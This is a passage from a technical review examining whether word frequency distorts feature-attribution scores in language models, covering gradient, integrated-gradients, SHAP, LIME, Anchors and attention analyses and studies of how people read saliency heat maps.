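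The study of behavioral phases had a similar problem with fastText, a system that represents words as vectors. The researchers used cosine similarity to measure how well a word's meaning fits the preceding words. With one set of fastText vectors, this measure correlated at 0.67 to 0.69 with the logarithm of word frequency. With another set, trained on different text by a different method, the correlation was about 0.35. They suspect that the first method gives rare words poorer vectors, which makes those words look less similar to their contexts than they are.

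Spreading vectors more evenly does not reliably fix the problem. When Yu and colleagues froze the vectors of rare tokens, the spread was much more even, but the frozen vectors stayed random and so carried no information about meaning.

### Do rare tokens have their own neurons?

A model might also handle rare tokens with separate components. Liu (2025), in *No Clustering, No Routing*, looked for these in GPT-2 XL and Pythia models, focusing on the neurons of the final feed-forward layer, each of which computes one number per token. Liu replaced each neuron's output with its average value and measured how much the loss changed on about 25,000 tokens from a web corpus, divided at the median frequency into common and rare.

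For common tokens, the influence of neurons fell steadily along a simple curve from the most influential to the least, but the top 15 to 20 neurons had more influence for rare tokens than this curve predicted. Liu calls these plateau neurons and concludes that rare tokens use extra capacity that common tokens do not require.

The plateau neurons did not appear to form a separate module. Liu grouped neurons by how closely their activity rose and fell together, and the plateau neurons clustered no more than randomly chosen ones. In Pythia-410M, their clustering scores were 0.03 and 0.05, compared with 0.04 for the random sets.

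The model also did not seem to send rare tokens to these neurons by a special route. Attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, had similar patterns for rare and common tokens, with a correlation of 0.89. Disabling the single most important head in Pythia-410M reduced the plateau neurons' activity by 7.8%, hardly more than the 7.1% for a random head. Disabling every head in a layer reduced it by 42%.

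The evidence that these neurons specialise in rare tokens is weaker than it looks. Liu measured the size of the change in loss but ignored its direction, so a neuron that worsens predictions of rare tokens counts the same as one that improves them. A neuron that made common tokens more probable everywhere could also have a large effect on the loss for rare tokens without specialising in them. The paper's main text defines "rare" as below the median frequency, but its appendix defines it as fewer than 100 occurrences in a training corpus. The clustering test had only 15 to 20 plateau neurons to work with, so it could easily miss a modest tendency for them to work together.

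## How could word frequency enter an attribution score?

Rare words may get different attribution scores from common ones simply because a method's formula responds to something that varies with frequency, such as the length of a word's vector. Whether this can happen depends on the method.

### How seven methods score the same sentence

Take the two-word film review "Truly sublime", in which "sublime" is the rarer word. Suppose a toy model represents "truly" by the number 1 and "sublime" by the number 2, and calculates how positive the review is as

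$$F = x_2 + x_1 x_2.$$

The output is 2 + 1 × 2 = 4. "Sublime" makes the review positive by itself, and "truly" only strengthens it.

The **gradient**, ∂*F*/∂*x*ᵢ, is the rate at which the output changes as a word's number changes. It is 2 for "truly" and 1 + 1 = 2 for "sublime". In a real model each word has a vector of hundreds of numbers, so its gradient is a vector too. Researchers turn it into one score by taking the mean of its entries, the sum of their absolute values, or the vector's length.

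**Gradient × input** takes the dot product of the gradient and the word's own vector:

$$\text{score}_i = \mathbf{x}_i \cdot \frac{\partial F}{\partial \mathbf{x}_i}.$$

This gives 2 for "truly" and 4 for "sublime".

A gradient can be zero even when a word matters. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of an output that rises from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. On the flat part the gradient is zero, although the input clearly raised the output. Their method, **integrated gradients**, starts from a baseline **x**′, an input meant to contain no information, and averages the gradient along a straight line to the real input:

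$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(\mathbf{x}' + \alpha(\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{x}'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

With a baseline of zero, the average gradient is 1 for "truly" and 1.5 for "sublime", so the scores are 1 and 3. They add up to 4, the difference between the outputs for the review and the baseline. This property is called completeness. Gradient × input lacks it, since its scores add up to 6.

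**Occlusion** removes one word at a time and measures how far the output falls. Removing "truly" lowers the output from 4 to 2, and removing "sublime" lowers it from 4 to 0, so their scores are 2 and 4.

**Shapley values** come from game theory. They add the words one at a time, in every possible order, and average what each word contributes when it arrives:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\text{orders}} \left[F(\text{earlier words and } i) - F(\text{earlier words})\right].$$

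"Truly" contributes 0 if it comes first and 2 if it comes second, which averages to 1. "Sublime" contributes 2 if it comes first and 4 if it comes second, which averages to 3. The number of orders grows very quickly with the length of the text, so SHAP methods usually estimate these values.

**LIME** makes many copies of the text with random words removed, runs the model on each, and fits a linear model to the results. If *z*ᵢⱼ is 1 when copy *i* keeps word *j* and 0 when it does not, and *y*ᵢ is the model's output for that copy, LIME looks for the coefficients β that minimise

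$$\sum_i \pi_i\Big(y_i - \beta_0 - \sum_j \beta_j z_{ij}\Big)^2$$

plus a small penalty on large coefficients. The weight πᵢ is larger for copies closer to the original. For "Truly sublime" there are four possible versions, with outputs of 0, 0, 2 and 4. Weighted equally and without the penalty, they give coefficients of 1 and 3.

**Attention weights** come from inside the model. An attention head compares a query vector **q** with a key vector **k**ₜ for each word, where *d* is the number of entries in each vector:

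$$\alpha_t = \frac{\exp(\mathbf{q}\cdot\mathbf{k}_t/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_u \exp(\mathbf{q}\cdot\mathbf{k}_u/\sqrt{d})}.$$

The toy model has no attention heads. If it had one with scaled dot products of 0 and 1.1, the attention weights would be 0.25 and 0.75.

| Method | "Truly" | "Sublime" |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 2 | 2 |
| Gradient × input | 2 | 4 |
| Integrated gradients | 1 | 3 |
| Occlusion | 2 | 4 |
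| Shapley values | 1 | 3 |
| LIME | 1 | 3 |
| Attention weights (invented) | 0.25 | 0.75 |

The gradient gives the rare word the same score as the common one, while the other methods score it two or three times as high. Integrated gradients and Shapley values agree here only because the toy model is simple. Sundararajan and colleagues show that if the output is the smaller of two inputs, 1 and 3, integrated gradients gives all the credit to the input of 1, while Shapley values split it equally.

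Attribution methods disagree more on real models. In *Evaluating Saliency Methods for Neural Language Models* (Ding and Koehn, 2021), a transformer predicted whether the next verb in a newspaper sentence should be singular or plural. When it was right, one would expect the highest-scoring noun to match the verb in number. The noun matched in 74% of cases with integrated gradients and in 55% with gradient × input, which was no more often than with random scores. A frequency effect found with one method may therefore not appear with another.

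### The model may rely more on rare words

Rare words are often more informative about a text's subject than common ones, so a model might depend on them more. If it does, a faithful score should be higher for rare words, and correcting it for frequency would make it less faithful.

However, models don't necessarily rely more on rare words. *What Context Features Can Transformer Language Models Use?* (2021) removed either the common or the rare words from the more distant parts of a model's context. The common words were the most frequent 2% of the vocabulary and made up 80% of the text. The model predicted better when only the common words were kept there than when only the rare ones were.

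This comparison favours common words, because there were four times as many of them. A single rare word may still contribute more than a single common one. In the same paper, removing everything except names and quantities from the distant context lost just 31% to 39% of its usable information. Many names are rare, so a small number of rare words may account for much of what a model gets from distant text.

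### The length of a word's vector

"Truly" and "sublime" have equal gradients in the toy model, but "sublime" gets twice the gradient × input score because its number is twice as large. The same holds for vectors. If two words have the same gradient **g** and one word's vector is twice the other's, then

$$\mathbf{g}\cdot(2\mathbf{x}) = 2\,(\mathbf{g}\cdot\mathbf{x}).$$

Training gives common and rare tokens different vectors. If an attribution score depends on vector length, it could therefore rise or fall with word frequency, depending on which words have longer vectors in a given model.

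A higher score for a longer vector can be correct. In a linear model, a vector twice as long in the same direction adds twice as much to the output. Sundararajan and colleagues also suggest that training tends to give unimportant words short vectors, in which case low scores for those words would be right.

The gradients may also differ. Many models rescale vectors to a standard length. If only a vector's direction affected the output, doubling its length would halve its gradient, so the score would not change.

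Scoring words by the length of the gradient alone avoids multiplying by the word's vector, but Ding and Koehn found in preliminary tests that it performed much worse than gradient × input.

### Are gradients smaller for common words?

In *Towards Operationalizing Right to Data Protection*, Java, Shahid and Agarwal (2024) argue that common words have smaller gradients. Their method, RegText, is meant to stop others from training useful models on a public dataset. It inserts rare words associated with particular labels, so that a model learns these false clues instead of the task.

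Their argument starts from information theory, where a token that occurs *f* times in a text of *N* tokens carries −log(*f*/*N*) of information, which falls as the token becomes more common. If the gradient is proportional to this information, it should fall too, and they conclude that it approaches zero for very frequent tokens.

The assumption of proportionality is doubtful for a sentiment classifier, because its gradients depend on the review's label and not on how surprising each word is. The conclusion about zero also does not follow, because the information in a token approaches zero only if the token makes up almost the whole text. A token that makes up a twentieth of the text still carries 3.0 units, compared with 13.8 for one that occurs once per million tokens.

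Java and colleagues also measured gradients in a small sentiment classifier that they trained on a mix of reviews and tweets for ten epochs (passes through the data). They added up each token's gradients and found that the total was smaller for more frequent tokens, even though those tokens contribute more gradients to it. One possible reason is that the gradients cancel out, since the paper defines the total as the length of a sum of vectors. A word that appears in both positive and negative reviews gets pulled in opposite directions, so its total can be small even if each gradient is large.

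These gradients also differ from the ones in an attribution score. Java and colleagues summed gradients of the training loss, while an attribution method uses the gradient of a finished model's output. For a classifier with two classes, the two are related by

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \mathbf{x}_i} = (p - y)\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial \mathbf{x}_i},$$

where *F* is the score before its conversion to a probability, *p* is the predicted probability of the positive class and *y* is 1 if the review is positive and 0 otherwise. If the model gives a positive review a probability of 0.99, the loss gradient is only a hundredth the size of the output gradient. A small loss gradient may simply mean that the model has already learned to classify the reviews in which the word appears. The RegText result therefore suggests that gradient-based scores are worth testing for a frequency effect, but it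 is not evidence that they have one.

### The baseline may be closer to some words than others

Integrated gradients measures how the output changes between a baseline and the real word. If the baseline lies near a word, the output has little distance over which to change, so the word tends to get a low score.

Suppose the gradient is always 1 for both "truly" and "sublime". With a baseline of 0, their scores are 1 and 2, so "sublime" scores twice as high as "truly". With a baseline of 0.9, their scores are 0.1 and 1.1, so "sublime" scores eleven times as high, although the model is the same.

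Researchers have not agreed on a baseline for text. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) lists four options for the model RoBERTa: a vector of zeros, the average of all the input vectors, the vector of the padding token (which fills up short texts), and the vector of the mask token (which replaces hidden words during training). Sundararajan and colleagues suggest zeros. *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?* (2020) found no clear pattern in scores from a zero baseline and suggests that this baseline may not suit word vectors.

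An average vector could be closer to common words than to rare ones. *Integrating Linguistic Theory and Neural Language Models* (2022) found that in the lower layers of three models, common tokens lie near the centre of the distribution and rare tokens lie further out. But this was the centre for ordinary text, where common tokens dominate. An average over the vocabulary counts every token once, so rare tokens influence it much more, and it may lie somewhere else.

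In *Sequential Integrated Gradients*, Enguehard (2023) recommends the mask token. He argues that the padding token's vector is untrained and could be close to some words by accident, whereas the mask token has replaced random words in training and so should be about equally close to all of them. Integrated gradients did much better on his faithfulness tests with the mask token. But if training hides words at random positions, the mask token replaces "the" far more often than "catamaran", so it could still be closer to common words.

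*Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (2024) supports using the mask token for a different reason. The model's output was 0.07 on a text of 100 mask tokens and 1.12 on a text of 100 padding tokens. An output near zero makes the scores easier to interpret because they add up to roughly the output for the real text. This result does not show that the mask token is equally far from common and rare words.

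Models such as GPT-2 have no mask token. According to *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), models that predict text from left to right never learn to treat zeros or padding as missing information, so neither is a good baseline for them.

Occlusion and LIME have a similar problem because they usually need a replacement for each word they remove. Oh and colleagues note that their test of how models predict rare words avoids replacements by cutting off all the text before a certain point. The remaining text is unaltered, but the method can only score the removed text as a block.

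### The output word has a frequency too

Replacing "France" with "Tuvalu" in "The capital of France is" also changes the right answer, from "Paris" to the much rarer "Funafuti". If the two country names get different scores, the reason could be the frequency of the country's name or of its capital's name.

The risk is greatest when the method explains a probability. The gradient of a probability *p* is

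$$\nabla p = p\,\nabla \log p.$$

Suppose the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.9 and "Funafuti" 0.09, and the country's name affects the log probability equally in both cases. The gradient score for "France" will be ten times that for "Tuvalu", only because "Paris" is ten times as probable.

Researchers can instead explain the logit, the score a model gives a token before converting it to a probability. The constant advantage GPT-2's prediction head gives common tokens then doesn't affect the gradient, because the gradient of a constant is zero. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021) treats integrated gradients of probabilities and of logits as separate versions of the method.

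*Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (2022) offers another option, which is to explain why the model preferred one word to another. If *q* is the model's output for a word, *y* is the word it predicted and *f* is an alternative, the score for input word *i* is

$$S_i = \left\lVert \nabla_{\mathbf{x}_i}\left(q(y\mid\mathbf{x}) - q(f\mid\mathbf{x})\right)\right\rVert_1.$$

For "Funafuti", the alternative might be "Apia", the capital of Samoa. Choosing an alternative about as common as the answer should reduce the influence of the output word's frequency, but it would not remove differences between the input words.

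### LIME on a linear model

For one kind of model, there is a theorem that shows exactly how frequency enters the score. The model is linear and uses TF-IDF, an older way of turning a document into numbers. TF-IDF multiplies the number of times a word occurs in the document by its inverse document frequency (IDF), which is higher for words found in fewer documents of a corpus. A common version is

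$$\text{IDF} = \ln\frac{N+1}{n+1} + 1,$$

where *N* is the number of documents in the corpus and *n* is the number that contain the word. The result is then divided by the length of the document's vector.

Mardaoui and Garreau (2021), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, proved that for such a model, LIME's coefficient for word *j* is approximately

$$\beta_j \approx 1.36 \times \lambda_j \times \text{TF-IDF}_j,$$

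where λⱼ is the model's weight for the word. The factor is above 1 because removing other words makes the document's vector shorter, which raises the TF-IDF values of the words that remain. The proof assumes that LIME weights all its copies equally and that no single word dominates the document. In their experiments, the formula also closely matched LIME with its default settings.

Consider a corpus of 9,999 documents and two words that each occur once in the review:

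| Documents containing the word | IDF | LIME coefficient at equal model weights |
|---|---|---|
| 99 | ln(10,000/100) + 1 = 5.61 | 3.3 times as high |
| 4,999 | ln(10,000/5,000) + 1 = 1.69 | 1 (reference) |

LIME correctly scores the rarer word higher, because the model multiplies each word's weight by its TF-IDF value, so the rarer word contributes 3.3 times as much to the output. This frequency effect comes from the TF-IDF features, which the model's developer chose. Training could offset it by giving the rarer word a smaller weight.

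LIME does not add the effect itself, as Mardaoui and Garreau's results for a different model confirm. If a model only checks whether a particular word is present, LIME gives that word a coefficient of 1 and every other word 0, however rare the word is.

### Anchors

*A Sea of Words* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2023) reports a similar result for Anchors, a method that looks for a small set of words that is enough to preserve the model's prediction. To test a set, Anchors keeps those words and randomly replaces each of the others with probability one half. By default, the prediction must stay the same at least 95% of the time.

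For a linear model on TF-IDF features, an idealised version of Anchors picks words in order of the model's weight times IDF, so it picks rarer words first when weights are equal. In tests on three review datasets, the overlap between the standard software's choices and this ranking was between 0.32 and 0.69, where 1 means identical sets of words. It rose to between 0.59 and 0.82 for reviews that the model classified with less confidence. When the model's confidence is very high, many different sets of words are sufficient for the prediction, and the software picks among them largely at random.

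Simple neural networks that also used TF-IDF showed a similar pattern, with the gradient in place of the model's weight. The overlap was between 0.45 and 0.76 across all reviews. This result is empirical and has no proof.

Anchors can also omit an important word because the word occurs too often in the document. Suppose a model calls a review positive only if it contains both "very" and "good". If "very" appears five times, the chance that at least one survives the random replacements is 1 − (1/2)⁵, or about 97%. This exceeds the 95% threshold, so Anchors omits "very" even though the model requires it. With four occurrences, the chance is about 94%, and Anchors includes "very". The method does cause this distortion, but the cause is repetition within one document, not frequency in training data.

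### Why these results do not transfer to transformers

Both results depend on IDF being part of the model's input. A transformer instead looks up a learned vector for each token, so any effect of frequency has to come through what the model learned.

Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, derived LIME's coefficients for a small attention model. For a single attention head and a word that occurs once, the coefficient is approximately

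$$\beta_j \approx \tfrac{3}{2}\,\mathbf{w}\cdot(\alpha_t\mathbf{v}_t - \alpha_h\mathbf{v}_h).$$

Here **w** is the weight vector of the final layer, and α*ₜ* and **v***ₜ* are the word's attention weight and value vector (the information the head takes from it). α*ₕ* and **v***ₕ* are the same quantities for the token that LIME puts in the word's place. The score has no IDF term, and it is near zero if the word's attention weight and value vector are close to those of its replacement.

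Frequency could still affect the score through the replacement, which in this analysis is the token for unknown words. Some models use that token in training for words too rare to be in their vocabulary, so its vector might resemble those of other rare words. This would lower those words' scores.

The formula also shows why attention weights can mislead. If **w** · **v***ₜ* is zero, the word contributes nothing to the output, no matter how high its attention weight is.

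The analysis covers only one layer, without the additional nonlinear steps of a full transformer, and the approximation works best for long documents. Lopardo and colleagues warn that errors could build up over many layers, so only experiments can settle the question for large models.

One way to do this is to train a model on a task with nothing to learn. In *Explanation Bias is a Product*, Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025) trained BERT and ModernBERT on sequences of tokens with random labels. In one dataset, every sequence contained the same punctuation marks in a random order. No mark predicted the label better than any other, so each should have received the top attribution score about equally often.

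Instead, the methods favoured certain marks. Kamp and colleagues measured this preference on a scale from 0 (none) to 1. For ModernBERT, the plain gradient scored 0.56 and integrated gradients 0.18. Since both methods explained the same models, at least part of the difference must come from the methods. The rest could come from the models, which may have learned arbitrary preferences in training even though the labels were random.

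Scores on two standard faithfulness tests were close to zero for every method and did not reveal the plain gradient's stronger bias. Kamp and colleagues did not compare common and rare words, but repeating their experiment with words from different frequency bands in place of the punctuation marks would test the effect of frequency directly.

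## Do measured attribution scores follow word frequency?

Attribution scores vary with word frequency in some experiments, but the pattern depends on the method, the model and how researchers combine the scores. Most of the evidence comes from comparing different words, so it cannot separate the effect of frequency from the effects of other properties that correlate with it. None of the studies reported here changes how often a word appears in training and then measures that word's attribution score.

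### SHAP scores in text classifiers

Dong, Guan and colleagues made the most direct comparison in *Towards Explainability in NLP* (2022). They fine-tuned BERT and two related models, RoBERTa and DistilBERT, for three tasks: judging whether film reviews are positive, sorting news stories by topic, and natural language inference. They then used SHAP to score the words in 1,000 test examples for each task.

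Within each part of speech, the analysis compared the frequency of words with attribution scores in the top 30% with the frequency of all words in that part of speech. This removes part of speech as a confound.

High-scoring words had a lower mean frequency in many cases, but the results differed between datasets and models, and median frequencies showed no clear difference. Dong and colleagues concluded that the relationship was uncertain. They then trained a model to predict SHAP scores, giving it each word's part of speech and position but not its frequency.

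A few very common words could produce this combination of a lower mean and a similar median. Suppose five nouns occur 10, 20, 30, 40 and 5,000 times. Their mean frequency is 1,020 and their median is 30. If the most common noun gets a low score and drops out, the mean falls to 25, while the median falls only from 30 to 25. In film reviews, that noun might be "film", which is common but of little use to a classifier predicting whether the reviewer liked the film. The SHAP results may therefore reflect low scores for a handful of uninformative words rather than a steady fall in scores as frequency rises.

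The frequencies also come from the fine-tuning data, not from the models' original training text. The film-review set had 20,000 examples averaging 17 words each, or about 340,000 words. A word that occurs once per million words of English would probably not appear in it, although the word may have appeared thousands of times in BERT's original training data. The study therefore cannot show whether SHAP scores follow frequency in that original data. It also compares averages without testing whether the differences are larger than chance would produce.

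### Attention weights and vector lengths

*Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) showed in BERT that two ways of analyzing the same attention layer can lead to different conclusions about word frequency.

An attention head updates the vector at position *i* by adding up vectors from all the positions in the text:

$$\mathbf{y}_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, f(\mathbf{x}_j).$$

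Here αᵢⱼ is the attention weight on token *j*, and *f*(**x**ⱼ) is the vector that the head computes from that token. A token with a large weight adds little if its vector is short. Kobayashi and colleagues therefore proposed measuring a token's importance by the length of the whole term, ‖αᵢⱼ*f*(**x**ⱼ)‖, rather than by the attention weight alone, which researchers often use.

Invented figures show how the two measures can disagree:

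| Token | Attention weight | Length of *f*(**x**) | Length of the term added |
|---|---|---|---|
| comma | 0.40 | 1 | 0.40 |
| catamaran | 0.10 | 6 | 0.60 |

The comma receives four times as much attention weight as "catamaran", but "catamaran" adds more to the output.

To see how frequency affects each part, the researchers ran 992 Wikipedia passages through BERT and averaged the weights and vector lengths for each token over all 144 attention heads. They took word frequencies from a reconstruction of BERT's training data. In the table of rank correlations, a positive number means that rarer words tend to have higher values.

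| Tokens included | Rarity and attention weight | Rarity and length of *f*(**x**) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.06 | 0.75 |
| Without special tokens, full stops and commas | 0.28 | 0.69 |

With all tokens included, attention weights appear unrelated to word frequency, while vector lengths follow it closely. Much of this contrast comes from full stops, commas and the special tokens that BERT adds to mark the start of the input and the end of each passage. These tokens are all among the 50 most common of about 30,000 vocabulary items, and they get very large attention weights. Without them, attention weights also tend to be higher for rarer words, though less consistently than vector lengths.

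For the special tokens, vector lengths are probably a better guide than attention weights. The more weight a head puts on the marker at the end of a passage, the shorter that marker's vector tends to be (rank correlation −0.69), so the two largely cancel out. As Kobayashi and colleagues note, Clark and colleagues found in 2019 that changing the weights on this marker did not affect BERT's predictions.

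The link between rarity and vector length also seems to come from BERT itself, not from the method of measurement, because the heads add these same vectors together. The researchers conclude that BERT reduces the contribution of very common words, which rarely help much in its training tasks. If so, higher scores for rare words could be faithful.

A correlation of 0.75 means the pattern is consistent, but it doesn't measure how large the differences are. Within a typical head, the standard deviation of vector lengths is 22% of their average, so the vector of a token one standard deviation above the average is about 1.6 times as long as that of a token one standard deviation below it.

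These lengths describe only what a token adds within one layer, and later layers may make little use of it. They also don't show whether gradient × input favours rare words, because that method multiplies the gradient by the model's input vectors, not by the vectors inside its attention heads.

### Patterns that come from averaging and adding

Some apparent frequency effects can come from how researchers combine scores. One example is in *Modeling Subjective Assessments of Guilt in Newspaper Crime Narratives* (Kreiss, Wang and Potts, 2020), which collected 1,821 short crime stories from local US news sites. At least five people read each story, rated how likely the suspect was to be guilty, and highlighted the passages that influenced them.

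The researchers then trained BERT-based models to predict the ratings and used integrated gradients to score the words. They averaged the scores across 20 models, each trained and tested on a different split of the stories. Some words raised the predicted guilt rating and others lowered it. The average scores varied most among rare words, as did the share of a word's occurrences that people highlighted.

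We would expect this even if frequency had no effect on the scores. If individual scores have a standard deviation of σ, the average of *n* independent scores has a standard error of

$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

The standard error is σ/5 for a word that occurs 25 times and σ/50 for one that occurs 2,500 times. The rarer word's average would therefore typically be ten times as far from its true value as the more common word's.

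People highlighted about 15% of words, and the same calculation applies to these highlights. If every occurrence of every word had a 15% chance of being highlighted, the share highlighted would typically differ from 15% by about 7 percentage points for a word with 25 occurrences and by 0.7 points for a word with 2,500. Kreiss and colleagues excluded words with fewer than 25 occurrences from their analysis of highlighting rates because the proportions for such words tend to be exaggerated.

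Their data also hint that averaging is responsible for the greater variation among rare words. The size of a word's attribution score was almost uncorrelated with how often people highlighted it (0.07), yet both measures vary most for rare words. Comparing the spread of individual scores, before any averaging, would show whether integrated gradients is really less stable for rare words.

#### Adding up attention

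Adding scores can create a frequency effect more directly. In *Decoding Self-Attention*, a paper for a 2026 conference on text statistics, Vanni, Longrée and Mayaffre compared attention with word counts in a very small GPT model with nearly 6 million parameters and two attention heads. They trained it separately on speeches by the French president Emmanuel Macron, works by Cicero, and Shakespeare's plays.

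The researchers cut the training corpus into overlapping 20-word segments and added up the attention between each pair of words over the entire corpus. They then compared this total with how often the two words occur near each other. The correlations ranged from 0.80 to 0.97, and the researchers conclude that attention mainly captures how often words occur together. They suggest that word counts could replace attention scores to save computation.

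The correlation is partly built into the calculation, however. If *n*_AB segments contain both words, and the average attention between them in those segments is *ᾱ*_AB, the total is

$$\alpha_{AB} = n_{AB} \times \bar{\alpha}_{AB}.$$

The number of co-occurrences is therefore one of the two factors in the total. The next table uses invented figures for three word pairs.

| Pair | Segments with both words | Average attention | Total attention |
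|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 1,000 | 0.05 | 50 |
| Less common | 100 | 0.05 | 5 |
| Rare | 10 | 0.20 | 2 |

The model gives the rare pair four times as much attention per occurrence, but that pair still has the lowest total. If the average attention were the same for every pair, total attention would correlate perfectly with the number of shared segments, but the correlation would not be evidence of what the model had learned. Testing whether attention follows frequency requires comparing the counts with the average attention per occurrence.

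For French and Latin, the correlation was highest when the researchers counted only words within two positions of each other, at 0.96 and 0.97. For English, it was highest for immediate neighbours, at 0.95. With a window of 40 words on each side, the correlations were between 0.82 and 0.86. This suggests that the model's attention goes mostly to nearby words. But Vanni and colleagues analysed only the 300 most common words in each corpus, so we can learn little from their study about how models treat rare ones.

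### Preferences between uninformative tokens

In the experiments described so far, some words should get higher scores because they matter more to the task. Kamp and colleagues avoided this problem by using random labels. Besides their test with punctuation marks, they ran two others, one on random mixtures of "table", "the" and full stops, and one on only full stops and commas.

They trained BERT and ModernBERT ten times on each dataset, with a different random seed each time, and the models did no better than guessing. The table shows how unevenly each of six attribution methods distributed the top score among tokens, from 0 (an even split) to 1. Integrated gradients × input, one of the six, multiplies the integrated-gradients score by the input once more.

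| Method | Punctuation, BERT | Punctuation, ModernBERT | "Table", "the", full stop, BERT | "Table", "the", full stop, ModernBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| LIME | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Gradient | 0.34 | 0.56 | 0.04 | 0.30 |
| Gradient × input | 0.16 | 0.34 | 0.02 | 0.16 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.03 | 0.14 |
| Integrated gradients × input | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.21 |

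No method scored the tokens in these two datasets completely evenly, and how uneven the scores were depended on the model. On the mixture of "table", "the" and full stops, the plain gradient scored tokens almost evenly for BERT but very unevenly for ModernBERT. A study of one model is therefore weak evidence that a method favours certain words in general.

All the runs for a given model started from the same pretrained version, so each token had the same frequency in the original training data. Yet the preferences changed somewhat across the ten runs, and by more than a simulation of purely random choices would produce. Pretraining frequency alone cannot explain those changes, but it could still explain part of any preference the runs shared.

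The experiment cannot show how large that part is, because Kamp and colleagues did not vary training frequency. "The" is much more common than "table", but the two words also differ in meaning and part of speech, so a preference for one over the other could have several causes.

#### Position and ordinary text

The methods also favoured certain positions. For ModernBERT, the plain gradient tended to give its top score to tokens near the start of the sequence. On the dataset of full stops and commas, its results were 0.66 away from an even split between positions. A preference for certain positions could look like a frequency effect in ordinary text, where common and rare words tend to appear in different places. Many English sentences begin with "the", for example, so a method that favours the first word would often favour a common one. A fair test of frequency would have to put common and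 rare words in the same positions.

In a second task, this time with a real pattern to learn, Kamp and colleagues trained the models to recognise whether a passage describes cause and effect. Both models did this almost perfectly. With BERT, LIME's top-scoring words were mostly causal verbs such as "produce" and "increases". With ModernBERT, integrated gradients scored some causal verbs highest, but also punctuation and words such as "the".

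Across the methods, function words and punctuation got the top score more often when a passage had no causal statement. High scores for very common tokens may therefore sometimes mean that the text contains no strong clue. But these tokens also make up a large part of any text, so they would often get the top score by chance.

### An experiment that would isolate frequency

Researchers could test whether frequency itself changes attribution scores by training the same model several times, varying how often a chosen word appears, and then scoring that word in identical test sentences. Wei and colleagues trained BERT this way with verbs, but they measured its errors rather than attribution scores. None of the studies reported here ran the whole experiment.

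The experiment would also have to establish how much each model relies on the word, since a score should change if the model's reliance does. Measuring reliance is hard, because deleting the word and observing the output is itself an attribution method. Researchers could instead fine-tune each model on examples where one word always determines the correct label and nothing else helps predict it. They would then know which word should get the top score. They could repeat the test with words that were common or rare in the original training data, keeping the number of fine-tuning examples the same. They would also need to check that each model had learned to use its word equally well, since a model may learn a rare word's role more slowly.

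Oh and colleagues' test with shorter contexts measured how the preceding text affects a rare word's surprisal. It cannot replace this experiment because it did not measure how the rare word affects the output.

### How people read heat maps

Software often displays attribution scores as a heat map, with a stronger colour behind words that have higher scores. Word frequency can affect how people interpret the heat map even if it does not affect the scores, because readers do not judge by colour alone.

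Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022), in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, showed people coloured sentences and asked them to rate, from 1 to 7, how important a particular word had been to the model. In their first study, 50 people each rated words in 150 short English reviews. The researchers assigned the colours at random, so any effect of a word's other properties on the ratings had to come from the readers. They used a regression to separate the effects of colour, word length, frequency and several other properties.

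Colour had by far the strongest effect on the ratings, as it should. But people also rated longer words higher, up to about eight letters, after which the ratings fell. One reason may be that longer words have a larger coloured area. Rare words tend to be longer, so the effect of length could make many fairly rare words look more important than their scores indicate.

People's own opinions also affected their ratings. They gave higher ratings to words with strong positive or negative meanings, which they would probably have used to judge the review themselves. One participant gave a red full stop only 3 out of 7 because they were unsure why it would be important. Readers may discount other very common tokens in the same way.

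#### Does frequency itself affect readers?

The published claims about frequency appear to conflict. *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues, 2023) cites the earlier paper for the claim that word length and frequency bias readers. But the earlier paper's conclusion does not list frequency among the influences that appeared in more than one of its studies.

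The statistical results explain the discrepancy. Each *p*-value in the table is the probability of an effect at least as strong as the one observed if the property had no influence on ratings.

| Experiment | Scores shown | Participants | *p* for word frequency | *p* for word length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schuff and colleagues, English reviews | Random | 50 | 0.11 | below 0.0001 |
| Schuff and colleagues, German fact-checking | Random | 25 | 0.28 | below 0.0001 |
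| Schuff and colleagues, English reviews | Integrated gradients | 60 | below 0.0001 | below 0.0001 |
| Jacovi and colleagues, English Wikipedia | Random | 64 | 0.84 | below 0.0001 |
| Jacovi and colleagues, English Wikipedia | SHAP | 36 | 0.64 | below 0.0001 |

Word length had a clear effect in all five experiments, but word frequency had a clear effect only in the third. The later paper's claim therefore holds for one earlier study, but neither of the paper's own experiments supports it.

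These tests check for an overall effect of frequency, so they could miss one that depends on a word's other properties. In the first English study, the effect of frequency depended on word length (*p* below 0.0001), the score shown (*p* = 0.0004) and how many sentences the person had already rated (*p* = 0.0001). In the German study, it also depended on word length (*p* = 0.005). The English analysis tested 28 pairs of properties, so one or two would probably pass the usual threshold of 0.05 by chance, but values this low are unlikely to be due to chance. Jacovi and colleagues left such combinations out because they made the regression unstable, so their results are not evidence for or against these effects.

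It is unclear why frequency had an overall effect only in the study with integrated gradients. Unlike random colours, real attribution scores are connected to the words, so the effect in that study might come from some other property that is related to frequency and that the regression missed. Readers may also rely more on their expectations when a heat map makes sense to them. The SHAP experiment also used real scores and found no effect, although it had fewer participants and used longer sentences on different subjects.

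In the integrated-gradients study, each participant saw some sentences with a bar chart above the words instead of coloured backgrounds. The bar chart removed the effect of word length, but frequency still affected the ratings (*p* below 0.0001), so readers were probably responding to the words themselves and not to the size of the coloured area. The word frequencies came from Wikipedia text. They are best understood as a rough measure of how familiar the words were to readers, because they don't measure what a particular model saw in training.

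#### The influence of neighbouring words

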